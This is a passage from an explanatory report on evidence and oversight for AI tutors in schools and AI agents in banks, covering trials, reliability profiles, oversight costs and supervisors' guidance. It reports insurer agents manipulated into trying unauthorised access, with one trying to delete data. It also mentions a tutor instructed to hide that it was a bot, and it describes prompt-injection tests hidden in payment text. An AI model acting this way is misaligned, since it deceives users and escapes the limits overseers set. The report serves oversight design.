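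How students use AI probably matters too. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, the gains lasted for students who asked AI to explain things and faded for those who had it write for them. But students chose how to use it, and only 9% of the AI users had it write for them, which is about seven people if half of the 211 students were allowed AI and 70% of those used it.

Google has also tested an AI tutor without a person approving each message. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 classes. For eight weeks, half the classes spent about half their maths lessons using Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of the Gemini chatbot. The teacher introduced the lesson, walked round the room while pupils worked with the tutor in pairs, and led a discussion afterwards. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing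 which classes had used Gemini.

The classes with Gemini gained 0.258 SD more than the others (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). Google equates this to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress, an estimate that reflects slow progress in low- and middle-income countries as much as Gemini's effect. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that questions in which pupils just asked for answers fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last.

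This trial is better evidence for AI tutoring than the British one, since it had ten times as many pupils and an independent test. It doesn't show what happens when a pupil uses a chatbot alone at home. Teachers trained for the lessons and prepared the opening prompts, and some of the gain may have come from their planning or from the pair work. Google paid for part of the trial and led the report. The final test came at the end of the eight weeks, too soon to show whether the gain lasted.

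Older students have done well with AI tutors in other experiments. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that, in a trial with 7,200 students, tools that lecturers designed for their own courses improved results in supervised exams. Adults who have chosen to study may be less likely than schoolchildren to let a chatbot do the work.

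In December, Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reported on a study in which an AI tool struggled to give pupils high-quality feedback. The researchers called the evidence for AI tutors "lacking" and noted that the government planned to use them anyway.

### Standards for products in English schools

The Department for Education first published safety expectations for AI products in January 2025. A year later it added standards on children's cognitive and emotional development, in *Generative AI*. These go well beyond blocking harmful content. A tutoring product should:

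- start with hints and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt
- track how often pupils ask it to do their thinking, and report this to teachers
- avoid flattery, human names and phrases such as "I think"
- have time limits that a pupil can't override
- alert the school's safeguarding lead to signs of distress or emotional dependence

The first of these matches the lesson of the Turkish trial. Some of the others would have required changes to LearnLM, whose instructions in the 2025 trial gave it a human name and told it not to reveal that it was a bot. Google and Eedi had told pupils beforehand that their tutors might use AI, and a human tutor read every message, but without a tutor the same instructions would deceive children.

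Developers should also publish a plan for monitoring the product's effect on children's development, with outcome measures and review dates. This is the most useful requirement for detecting harm that develops slowly, but the department doesn't name a test or a comparison group. The standards make suppliers responsible for assuring that their own products comply, so a school may have little evidence of compliance beyond the supplier's claim.

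The standards don't require a person to approve messages or even watch the conversation. *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reported in June that tutors were worried about a lack of human oversight in the government's programme and wanted a say before it started. Research is lagging behind. That month, England's main education research funder opened a £2.5 million fund to study whether pupils are handing their thinking over to AI, according to *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning* (Kenney, 2026).

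### How a school could detect slow harm

If an AI tutor slowly weakens pupils' learning, the school has no incorrect message to find and nobody obvious to blame. Professionals who rely on AI may lose skills, but pupils who rely on it may never acquire them, and their practice scores could still look excellent. The reports on "offloading" that the government wants from vendors could give an early warning, but because they only record what pupils ask for, schools would still need another way to find out what pupils can do.

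Trials of AI tutors should measure how well pupils do on a supervised test taken without AI. Someone other than the vendor should write the test, and the markers shouldn't know which pupils had the tutor. Oxford MeasurEd's test in Sierra Leone is a good model because half the questions covered topics taught during the trial and half covered broader maths. A test of only the taught topics might not show whether pupils had neglected one skill while the tutor drilled them in another.

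Pupils should take a test before they start using the AI tutor and again at the end of the term. A third test some months later would be worthwhile, since gains can fade. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, the advantage in test scores fell by nearly half in a week. The third test should include topics that build on what pupils learned with the tutor, such as equations for those who learned negative numbers.

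The school also needs a comparison group, because nearly all pupils improve over a year. It would be better to choose at random which classes get the tutor than to compare keen users with other pupils, since keen users are probably more motivated. The other classes would get the same amount of practice without the tutor, and could start using it after the third test, when the comparison is complete.

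Schools that don't want to leave pupils out can join a trial that gives the tutor to different year groups in different schools. NFER's *Evaluation of Whizz Education* used this design to test an older maths program in 63 primary schools. In secondary schools, one school might give the tutor to Years 7 and 9 and another to Years 8 and 10, so that every school would get the tutor and every year group would have a comparison group.

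Sharing a trial also solves a problem of numbers. With an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the smallest effect a trial can reliably find is roughly:

smallest effect = 2.8 × √(2 × (1 − R²) / n)

Here n is the number of pupils in each group, and R² is the share of the variation in final scores that the first test predicts. If R² is 0.5 and a school splits a year group of 180 pupils in half, the smallest effect it can reliably detect is about 0.3 SD. One school could therefore easily miss a loss of 0.2 SD, which is equal to more than half the average benefit of human tutoring. To detect a loss of 0.1 SD, schools would need nearly 1,600 pupils between them, and more if they assigned whole classes instead of individual pupils.

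Trials on that scale have begun. Brazão (2026), in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, registered a second Eedi trial that keeps each pupil on one kind of support for a term and uses an independent maths test. Human tutors still supervise the AI's messages. The trial has 1,525 pupils, according to Eedi's *Launched*. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a year-long Eedi trial that will cover about 5,900 pupils in 2026–27 and include a separate analysis of those from low-income families.

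Looking at results by group matters because an average can hide harm to the weakest pupils. In Sierra Leone, the benefit shrank by about 0.2 standard deviations (SD) for each SD a pupil started below average. On that trend, a pupil who started 1 SD below average gained only about 0.06 SD, and one who started further behind gained nothing. A school that bought an AI tutor to help its struggling pupils should check those pupils' results first, and decide before the trial how large a loss would make it stop.

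## AI agents in bank service and operations

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs because an AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. A month later it admitted this was a mistake and withdrew the cuts. The dispute was mostly about the bank's estimate of how much work the bot had saved, rather than how well the bot served customers.

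### The Commonwealth Bank voice bot

CBA's AI voice bot went live on the bank's enquiries line in June. It identifies what callers want and passes them to a specialist when necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank said automating simple queries freed its staff for other work.

Press accounts differ on what the bank claimed. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that the bank insisted the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) describes the 2,000 as a reduction the bank expected, which would have been a much weaker reason to dismiss anyone.

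Call-centre staff told their union that calls were going up. The Finance Sector Union says in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union also says it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank wouldn't be open about call volumes. The union had an obvious interest in the outcome, but overtime is easy to check in payroll records, and the bank later conceded that calls had risen.

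The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. The union was still expecting another hearing on 25 August, so the bank, not the tribunal, made the finding of error. The bank apologised to the 45 workers and let them choose between their old job, another job at the bank and a redundancy payment.

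A 63-year-old former employee named Sullivan confronted the bank's directors at its annual meeting. She had spent her last few years there teaching its "Bumblebee" chatbot how to respond to customers and had expected another job when that work ended, but the bank made her redundant after 25 years. The chairman, Paul O'Malley, told the meeting, "We made a mistake," according to Michael West Media's *Worker who lost job to chatbot confronts bank bosses*.

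The bank has since cut other jobs. Bloomberg (2026) reported in April that the bank would cut 43 jobs at its subsidiary Bankwest, after a round of about 300 cuts, but that automation directly affected only six of the 43.

### What the bank could have measured

The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. Suppose staff answer 50,000 calls a week, then demand grows by 3,000 calls and the bot handles 2,000. Staff now answer 51,000 calls instead of the 53,000 they would have answered without the bot, but the bank still needs more people than before.

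Even if the bot did save 2,000 calls a week, that was probably too few to justify the cuts. If 45 people each work 35 hours a week, they work 1,575 hours in total, so each avoided call would have had to take about 47 minutes to account for their work. At a more plausible ten minutes a call, the bot would have saved about 333 hours a week, the work of nine or ten people. The bank may have counted other savings, but it hasn't published them.

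The bank also had little margin for error. Information Age reports that it had 2,400 contact-centre staff, so it was trying to cut about 2% of them. A 2% rise in calls would have cancelled that saving, and the bank had only a few weeks of data when it announced the cuts.

The most useful figure would have been the total time staff spent on calls each week, including overtime, compared with the same weeks a year earlier. Counting calls alone isn't enough, because a bot that takes the easy ones leaves staff with longer ones. The bank should also have counted how many customers rang again within, say, a week, because a caller who gives up on the bot and tries again the next day may be recorded as a success.

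The bank could have measured the bot's effect by sending a random tenth of callers straight to a person for a couple of months, then comparing staff time and repeat calls for the two groups. A school needs some classes without an AI tutor for the same reason. The trial would have required the bank to keep paying 45 salaries for a little longer, but it had to do that anyway.

Information Age reports that Klarna, a Swedish payments company, replaced customer service staff with AI chatbots and then rehired some of them. The rehiring doesn't show that the chatbots failed at most of the work, since a company with a good chatbot can still dismiss too many people. Commonwealth Bank changed its plans while its 45 workers could still keep their jobs, but Klarna did so only after staff had lost theirs.

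### An agent with its own login

Other agents work where customers don't see them. A report by the consultancy McKinsey, summarised by the Argentine news site Infobae, calls the more capable ones digital co-workers because they keep track of a case and carry it through several systems. One American bank, which Infobae doesn't name, used them for fund accounting, reviews of its software architecture, and reconciliation (checking that two sets of records match). They cut manual work by 40–50% in one of these areas.

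McKinsey recommends that each agent have its own identity in the bank's systems, with only the permissions it needs for its task. Its credentials should determine which data it can read, whether it can change records, and how the bank will withdraw its access. For example, a reconciliation agent might be allowed to read two ledgers and open a ticket when they don't match, but not to change either ledger.

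If the agent used an accountant's login instead, it could do everything she can, including things nobody meant it to do. The bank's records would attribute its actions to her. And if it misbehaved, the bank couldn't shut it out without shutting her out too.

Each agent should have a human owner who is accountable for its purpose, permissions and incidents, and the bank should keep a central register of agents and owners. If a customer or regulator asks about a decision, the bank should be able to reconstruct the data, policy and approval behind it. Naming an owner would at least settle who is accountable for a bad refund when nobody approves each refund individually, although the owner of an agent that handles thousands of cases will be accountable for many they have never seen.

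Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent's errors can do, but they don't make errors less likely or ensure that the agent does its job well. An agent that misreads a ledger wastes a few hours of someone's time if it can only open tickets, but it might send money to the wrong company if it can also make payments.

### What BNY and DBS count

BNY, a large American bank that holds and administers investments for other institutions, says 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its Eliza platform. The figure appears in a case study published by OpenAI, which supplies BNY, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) repeats it. Eliza supports more than 125 live AI uses, or about one for every 160 of those employees. Large teams may share each use, or most of what employees build may never go into regular service.

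At DBS, a Singapore bank, about 1,500 employees use specialised agents to draft corporate credit assessments. These assessments describe a company's finances and the risks of lending to it, and help the bank decide whether to lend and on what terms. As with a medical scribe's notes, the hardest errors to catch are probably omissions, such as a debt the agent left out.

Companies also count different things when they describe their use of AI. In another example from Hsu and colleagues, the payments company Stripe counts pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents wrote and people approved.

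| Company | What it counts | Figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNY | Employees building agents | 20,000 | How many of their agents do regular work |
| BNY | Live AI uses | Over 125 | How many are agents |
| DBS | Employees for whom agents draft assessments | About 1,500 | How much the bankers have to correct |
| Stripe | Agents' code changes accepted each week | Over 1,300 | How many changes reviewers rejected |
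| Unnamed American bank | Manual work saved in one area | 40–50% | Whether the quality of the work changed |

All of these figures come from the companies or from a consultancy that advises banks on AI, and none is an error rate. Independent evidence wouldn't be especially hard to get. DBS could give credit officers unlabelled drafts about the same companies, some written by agents and some by bankers, much as the Veterans' researchers did with medical notes. This would be faster than waiting years to see which loans went bad.

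Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, an article for the trade publication Risk.net, advise taking banks' claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt", since there is no clear definition of adoption or way to gauge the return. An unnamed executive at a conference in Copenhagen said AI had "become a game of marketing", according to Norman's *AI in banks?*. An anonymous remark is weak evidence, but the head of Evident, a firm that tracks banks' adoption of AI, also called the uses so far "very surface-level" in October 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Banks’ AI cost-cutting benefits won’t last, will ‘erode’ profits*. Banks may well have started using AI more extensively since then.

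### Agent reliability profiles

Hsu and colleagues want banks to replace loose claims of this kind with testable ones. Mike Hsu used to run the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, and several of his co-authors work with MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. Their September 2026 working draft defines agent reliability as "assurance that an agent will operate within intended bounds and limits". In everyday use, reliability means getting the work right, which their tests also cover in part.

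An agent reliability profile is a short document about one agent as one bank has set it up. If the bank gives the same product different permissions in another department, that agent needs another profile. The profile states four limits, each of which a tester can try to prove false:

| Limit | What the bank states | How a test could prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How much the agent does without a person | Approval records show that people accept its proposals without thinking |
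| Domain | The task, data, customers and countries it may deal with | It carries on with a case from outside the domain |
| Actions | What it may do and what it must never do | It attempts a forbidden action, or its login would allow one |
| Controls | The safeguards around it, such as spending caps and logs | A safeguard exists on paper but not in the running system |

Autonomy has five tiers:

- T0: the agent only reads or suggests, and a person does the task.
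- T1: it carries out single actions when a person asks.
- T2: it does a task in several steps, but a person approves every action that matters.
- T3: it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a defined hazard.
- T4: it acts without approval inside limits that software enforces, and stops safely if it can't continue.

T2 is therefore a form of review before release, and T3 relies on escalation. Hsu and colleagues put an agent in T2 only if reviewers actually evaluate its proposals before approving them. Testers look at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They also slip in wrong proposals, block them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. If the reviewers approve nearly everything by reflex, the agent belongs in T3, regardless of the bank's policy.

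The paper sorts actions into 12 classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo. Reading a file comes first, and moving money and filing reports with regulators come near the end. On this scale, an agent that reads files on its own is less dangerous than one that prepares a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. That seems right, though Hsu and colleagues add that the comparison can depend on how sensitive the files are.

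Profiles come with three levels of evidence. At Level 1 the bank only describes the agent from its own documents and settings, at Level 2 it tests the agent itself, and at Level 3 an independent assessor does the testing. Each limit gets a level, and the profile as a whole gets the lowest of the four:

overall level = min(autonomy, domain, actions, controls)

A bank that paid an outsider to test its agent's permissions but only claimed that people check the agent's work would have a Level 1 profile. Without this rule, banks could advertise their strongest result and leave out their weakest.

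### A profile for money-laundering alerts

One example in the paper is an agent that works on money-laundering alerts. A bank's monitoring software flags unusual transactions, and an analyst normally decides whether to close each alert or investigate further. The agent does the first part of that work at tier T2. It covers ordinary customers' accounts and two patterns, structuring (splitting up cash to stay below a reporting threshold) and rapid movement of funds.

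Suppose a customer deposits $9,500 in cash on each of three consecutive days, just under the $10,000 threshold for the reports American banks must file. The agent reads her account history and finds that she owns a restaurant that often takes in that much over a weekend. It drafts an explanation and recommends closing the alert, and an analyst approves or rejects the recommendation. The agent is not allowed to close the case itself, contact the customer, freeze her account or report her to the authorities. It can read customer data but not change it.

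Applied to this agent, the paper's methods would lead to tests such as these:

- Show the analyst a recommendation to close an obviously suspicious alert, and see whether she rejects it.
- Give the agent a case of laundering through false trade invoices, which is outside its domain, and see whether it stops.
- Hide an instruction to close the case in the text of a payment, and see whether the agent tries to obey.
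- Use the agent's login to try to change a customer's record.

The agent must also meet several minimum conditions, or floors, that good results elsewhere can't offset. It must not attempt a forbidden action or invent facts in its explanations, and it must recognise cases outside its domain often enough and handle customer data properly. The profile expires after a month, or sooner if the bank changes the model, the tools or the controls.

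An agent could meet all of these floors while recommending that every alert be closed, as long as each summary was accurate, and this would help money launderers. Level 2 testing is meant to measure whether an agent does its task correctly, but this example sets no minimum for it. A bank should add one, for example by capping the share of truly suspicious alerts that the agent may recommend closing.

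Hsu and colleagues also do not specify how many times to repeat each test. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a forbidden attempt show only that the rate is probably below 1%, so the bank would still depend on its other controls to stop some attempts. Running thousands of tests every month would be more convincing but expensive.

### What the profiles leave unproven

The profiles are still a proposal. Hsu and colleagues say the next step is to compile them for real agents. They list as open questions whether different reviewers would classify the same agent the same way, whether planted errors predict how people handle real unusual cases, and which measures predict actual incidents. Until these questions are answered, a bank can't know whether an agent with a good profile is less likely to cause harm than one without a good profile.

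Banks also have a reason to describe their agents favourably, and at the first two levels nobody outside the bank tests the description. Level 3 needs qualified assessors and rules on conflicts of interest, but the proposal settles neither. A profile also does not cover fairness or whether cybersecurity is adequate, so an agent that unfairly recommended investigating customers from one country more often could still have a perfect profile.

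On platforms such as BNY's, where thousands of employees can build agents from shared parts, one overly broad permission may appear in hundreds of agents. Hsu and colleagues would give the platform its own profile, with limits that no agent built on it could exceed. If one agent broke those limits, every profile that relied on the platform would become void. This rule is logical, but a bank that depended on hundreds of these agents would be very reluctant to declare a breach.

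The proposal could still be useful if these problems persist. Comparing an agent's written permissions with its actual ones takes fairly little work, and might reveal that an agent described as read-only can change records. A bank can correct that without waiting for an agreed standard.

### The cost of human oversight

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight makes up 70–75% of the variable running costs of an AI agent that does a customer service task in a bank. Tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, make up 20–25%. McKinsey bases this estimate on its own experience and doesn't say how many banks or agents it covers.

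The estimate also leaves out fixed costs, such as cloud computing and the data scientists who maintain the agent. In another McKinsey example, an agent that helps new customers open accounts costs $10,000 to $15,000 a year for 2,500 customers and $15,000 to $20,000 for 5,000. The extra 2,500 customers add $5,000, or $2 each, which leaves $5,000 to $10,000 in fixed costs. If oversight takes 70–75% of the $2, as it does for the service agent, it makes up 23–38% of the total cost at 2,500 customers and 35–50% at 5,000. Oversight therefore becomes a larger share of the cost as a bank gives its agent more work, which makes it more tempting to cut.

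McKinsey expects experts to review 10–20% of the cases in which an agent handles a new customer. By the same figures, each review costs roughly $7 to $15, enough to pay a reviewer earning $60 an hour for 7 to 15 minutes. Halving the number of reviews would cut the variable cost by about 36%, compared with about 11% from halving spending on tokens.

The loss from cutting reviews depends on how many errors they catch and how serious those errors are. Suppose the agent gets 5% of cases wrong, and reviewers check a random 15% of cases and catch 60% of the errors they see. For every 1,000 customers, the bank spends about $1,450 on review and catches four or five errors, at about $320 each. That is very good value if one of the errors would have given a money launderer an account, but poor value if they are all misspelt addresses. The bank pays for reviews out of this year's budget, but it may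 not be fined for accepting a launderer until after the manager who cut the reviews has changed jobs.

McKinsey adds to this pressure by advising banks to redesign their work so that fewer cases need a person and reviews are simpler. McKinsey's *The AI-powered bank* lists 20–30% lower quality assurance costs, due to fewer manual reviews, as a benefit of AI. McKinsey's *Banking and AI* (2026) predicts that human involvement will "decrease significantly" over time, and McKinsey's *Banking's agentic AI opportunity* includes a scenario with about 20 agents for every human. If one person had to supervise all 20, they would have 24 minutes of an eight-hour day for each agent, however many cases it had handled.

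According to Infobae, McKinsey recommends that a person authorise credit decisions, fraud cases and powerful access rights, with sampled review only for medium-risk work. ANI's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* reports that McKinsey suggests checking samples instead of every output, but warns that in regulated work this is a decision about compliance and risk as well as efficiency.

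The same article describes a bank that tested AI on its checks of new customers. The bank set minimum scores of 80% for accuracy and 70% for consistency, meaning how often the system gives the same answer to the same input. The lowest consistency in the published results was 72%, so that system passed even though about one run in four gave a different answer. An agent that only just met the accuracy standard would get 200 of 1,000 cases wrong. If people reviewed a random 20% of cases, the top of McKinsey's range, they would not see about 160 of those errors.

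Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks should find out which checks catch serious problems or change what the agent does, and which only cause delay. MongoDB sells technology to banks that want to automate, but the suggestion is sensible. He accepts that a bank may need to keep some checks for audit even if they rarely change anything. Banking supervisors may also require some of them.

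Oversight may not remain the largest variable cost. *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* (Bautzer, Reuters, November 2026) reported that spending on tokens could reach 20% of banks' total labour costs, partly because agents use tokens to communicate with each other. If the token bill for McKinsey's service agent tripled and its reviewers did the same work, oversight would fall from 70–75% of the variable cost to about half. The bank would then have a larger total bill to reduce, and it might still find reviewers easier to cut than tokens.

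## What financial supervisors require of AI agents

Human review is expensive, so a bank left to itself may cut it too far. Financial supervisors can counter this by inspecting the bank's controls and demanding changes. Supervisors in Britain and the United States have so far relied mainly on advice, questions and older rules that don't mention agents.

The broadest advice comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The FSB published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) as a draft on 10 June 2026 and in final form on 15 October. The first four of its 12 practices concern the whole organisation, and the other eight concern each AI system from design to retirement. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the final versions. The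 right-hand column below gives an example of each practice for an agent that refunds disputed fees.

| Practice | What a bank might do |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | The board decides whether agents may move customers' money at all |
| 2. Governance and accountability | A named manager answers for the agent |
| 3. AI risk management | Staff enter the agent and its risks in a central register |
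| 4. Organisational adaptability | The bank revises its controls as agents gain new abilities |
| 5. Risk assessment | Staff estimate the damage from wrong refunds, before launch and afterwards |
| 6. Technology selection | The bank uses a simple fixed rule instead if an agent adds nothing |
| 7. Data governance | Staff check that fee records are complete and current |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | Staff can find out why the agent refused a refund |
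| 9. Performance management | Staff test the agent and keep measuring its errors |
| 10. Human oversight | A person approves large or unusual refunds |
| 11. Cyber and ICT security | Testers try to trick the agent into paying strangers |
| 12. Third-party risk management | The bank plans for the vendor changing or withdrawing the model |

The Financial Stability Board's (FSB's) sound practices for AI adoption are voluntary, and a small bank or a low-risk use may need only some of them. A bank that follows them must still comply with local law. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a note on the June draft, the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence national supervisors. A bank that ignores them may therefore have to explain why to its supervisor, even if it has broken no rule.

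### When an agent must ask a person

The tenth practice matters most for agents. The FSB's draft describes several forms of human oversight, including "human-in-the-loop", which is review before release, and "human-on-the-loop", which combines occasional checks with escalation.

Two other forms of oversight could leave most of an agent's decisions without human review. In the first, a "human-in-command" decides how much freedom an agent has and sets its limits. The FSB considers this suitable for highly autonomous systems. In the second, "AI-in-the-loop", software monitors the AI and people respond to the software's alerts. The FSB thinks banks may need this as they use AI for more tasks.

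A bank should choose among these forms based on the task's importance and risk, the system's autonomy and complexity, and how well people can explain its outputs. In June the FSB suggested that agents should need human approval for actions that are high-risk or go beyond their original scope. For agents that handle money, it suggested requiring one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value, or keeping agents out of payment systems so that a person has to make each payment.

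The October version is firmer than the draft. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. Banks still have to choose the triggers themselves, according to the Greek news site Infocom. The draft already contained the basic idea, so the main change is that a bank without explicit triggers now more obviously falls short of the guidance.

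A trigger does not work if the agent can bypass it. DIGIT describes a case study in the final report. A large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems without authorisation. One agent tried to delete data files. A bank should therefore enforce an agent's limits through the permissions on its login as well as through its instructions.

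### One refund, step by step

The draft also contains most of the parts of a system for controlling agents while they work. For example, suppose a customer disputes a $35 overdraft fee, and the bank has decided that refunds above $100 need approval. The controls could work like this:

1. The agent signs in under its own identifier. It has permission to read fee records and request refunds, and nothing else.
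2. The bank's software opens this customer's account to the agent only while her case is open.
3. The agent requests a refund, and separate software checks the amount and whether the request is within the agent's scope.
4. Because $35 is below the limit, the payment goes through. At $135, a person would see the request and the evidence before deciding.
5. The log records the data and tools the agent used, its reasons at each decision, the outcome and the name of anyone who approved it.
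6. Monitoring software looks for odd patterns, such as the agent reading accounts that have nothing to do with its cases, and alerts a person.

If the error rate of a bank's refund agent rises, the bank could require approval for every refund until staff have found the cause. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) recommends deciding in advance what should trigger this kind of change.

The bank needs to cap the daily total of refunds as well as the size of each one, because a faulty agent could send 1,000 wrong refunds of $99, or $99,000 in total, without reaching the limit on a single refund. The log can reliably show which records the agent opened, but the reasons the agent gives may not be what actually caused its decision. The FSB acknowledges that this kind of record doesn't fully explain a decision.

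### The "synthetic employee"

In its June advice on overseeing agents, the FSB suggested that banks with a growing number of agents adapt their human resources controls and treat them as "synthetic employees". It removed this suggestion in October. The new text warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to CNA. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes a warning that an agent's actions and abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts.

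The FSB said it strengthened its advice on agents because of comments on the draft, growing interest among banks, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. The new wording suggests that the FSB also came to see comparing agents to employees as misleading.

Comparing AI agents to employees has some merit, because banks have long experience of controlling people who might make mistakes or steal. A new clerk gets a job description, a manager and a login with limited access. A colleague has to approve her larger payments, and the bank closes her login when she leaves. An agent needs a version of each of these controls. Managers who know little about software already understand them, and a manager who thinks of an agent as a member of staff may be more likely to ask who supervises it.

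But some controls work only because employees are human. If a manager tells a clerk to clear 200 money-laundering alerts by Friday, the clerk knows that the manager doesn't want her to close them unread, and that she could lose her job if she did. An agent might close them all unread because that satisfies the instruction, and the bank can't deter it by threatening to fire it.

A record of 5,000 well-handled cases is also a less reliable guide to the next 100 for an AI agent than for a clerk, because the agent may be running on a different model by next week.

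A rule that two people must approve a payment may give much less protection if two copies of the same agent do the approving. If two employees each miss 10% of bad payments, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of bad payments will get past both. Two copies of an agent that also misses 10% are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so nearly 10% could get past both. A bank that treated the second copy as a second employee could therefore miss almost ten times as many bad payments as it expected.

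The FSB was probably right to drop the phrase. It lost little, because it had separately recommended the most useful controls in its draft, including individual identifiers and the minimum necessary permissions. The phrase could also have encouraged managers to blame the agent, although the FSB wrote in the draft that institutions and individuals remain ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

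### Singapore's guidelines

Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), led the group responsible for the FSB's work, according to an FSB press release (2026). MAS had proposed its own guidelines on AI risk in November 2025, covering agents as well as older kinds of AI. Under these, banks would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it.

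The last of these criteria is useful for assessing agents. If two banks use the same credit model, the one that lets an agent act on the result without human involvement relies on the model far more and should have stricter controls.

MAS guidelines have more practical force than the FSB's practices, because MAS supervises the banks that receive them. Departing from the guidelines isn't an offence, but MAS can take it into account when it assesses how risky a bank is.

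### What American supervisors asked

In autumn 2026 the US Federal Reserve, Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation were questioning banks about their AI agents, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by Khaleej Times. The report relies on unnamed sources, and all three agencies declined to comment.

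The questions are sensible, but a bank could answer most of them with a policy document. The right-hand column lists evidence that would be harder to produce without working controls.

| What supervisors asked about | What a bank could show them |
|---|---|
| Limits on agents, and safeguards against exceeding them | Results of attempts to do forbidden things with the agent's login |
| Monitoring, approval and audit of agents' actions | The full log of a case that the supervisor picks at random |
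| Human involvement in key decisions | Cases in which a person changed the agent's decision |
| Ways to shut agents down | The time it took in the latest drill |

The agencies questioned banks in writing and in person. According to Reuters' sources, they were still gathering information and weren't yet telling banks what to do. The questions therefore create no new rule, but a bank would be unwise to ignore them because they come from its supervisor.

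Shutting down an agent can be difficult, and any delay leaves staff with more changes to review. If an agent changes 50 records a minute and staff take 20 minutes to stop it, they have 1,000 records to check. The FSB acknowledges in its draft that people may find it "difficult or impossible" to override or repair what an agent has done. Stephen T, an individual who responded to the draft, points to this admission and recommends that the final text call for tested deactivation in the riskier cases.

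The bank also needs someone to do the agent's work once it has stopped. Reuters reports that supervisors in the euro area want banks to be able to switch AI systems off and restart them in a controlled way, and that some firms still had significant gaps. A bank that has dismissed the staff an agent replaced may be unable to keep the agent switched off for long.

The Federal Reserve and the Comptroller's office had already dealt with a related problem in SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk. SR 11-7 defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. The agencies wanted informed and sufficiently independent people to challenge each model's assumptions and results. Like other American supervisory guidance, SR 11-7 didn't have the force of law.

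That definition fits a credit score well but an agent less well, because an agent may read an email, look up a customer and change her record without producing any estimate. A bank could check the credit score inside a lending agent thoroughly and still not know whether the agent would send the decision to the wrong applicant.

### Named managers in Britain

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) doesn't plan new rules for AI. On 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice, which National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) summarises. The examples aren't binding, but they show how the FCA expects firms to apply binding rules.

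The Senior Managers and Certification Regime is the most important of these for accountability. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. The FCA can take action against her personally if the firm breaks a rule in her area and the FCA can show that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The FCA now expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce the risks of AI in their areas, and to get expert help where they need it.

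Suppose a bank's lending agent starts refusing people because it misreads self-employed income. The head of lending couldn't defend herself by saying that the technology department had bought the agent. Her defence would be much stronger if she had seen test results for self-employed applicants, set a limit on errors and acted when the figures got worse. Making a particular manager responsible is a clear advantage over schemes that tell a company to hold humans accountable without naming any. But an agent can make serious errors even if the manager has taken every reasonable step, and she may then face no penalty.

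The FCA found that some firms began using AI tools before deciding how to govern them. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge a decision, and firms that added governance later still had gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process for testing and approving AI uses. The FCA also wants human oversight to be meaningful rather than a formality, though this is hard to measure.

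The FCA runs a scheme called AI Live Testing, which supports firms in testing AI in real market conditions before they use it widely. This should reveal problems that a laboratory test would miss, and it lets the FCA learn about AI before deciding whether its existing rules are adequate. Firms remain responsible for what happens to their customers.

### Updating a record and refusing a loan

The FSB's criteria lead to very different controls for different tasks. A bank might apply them to two of its agents as follows:

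| | Updating a customer's phone number | Refusing a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Likely harm from an error | Usually small and easy to reverse | Potentially large and hard to notice |
| Approval before the action | None for most customers | A person approves every refusal |
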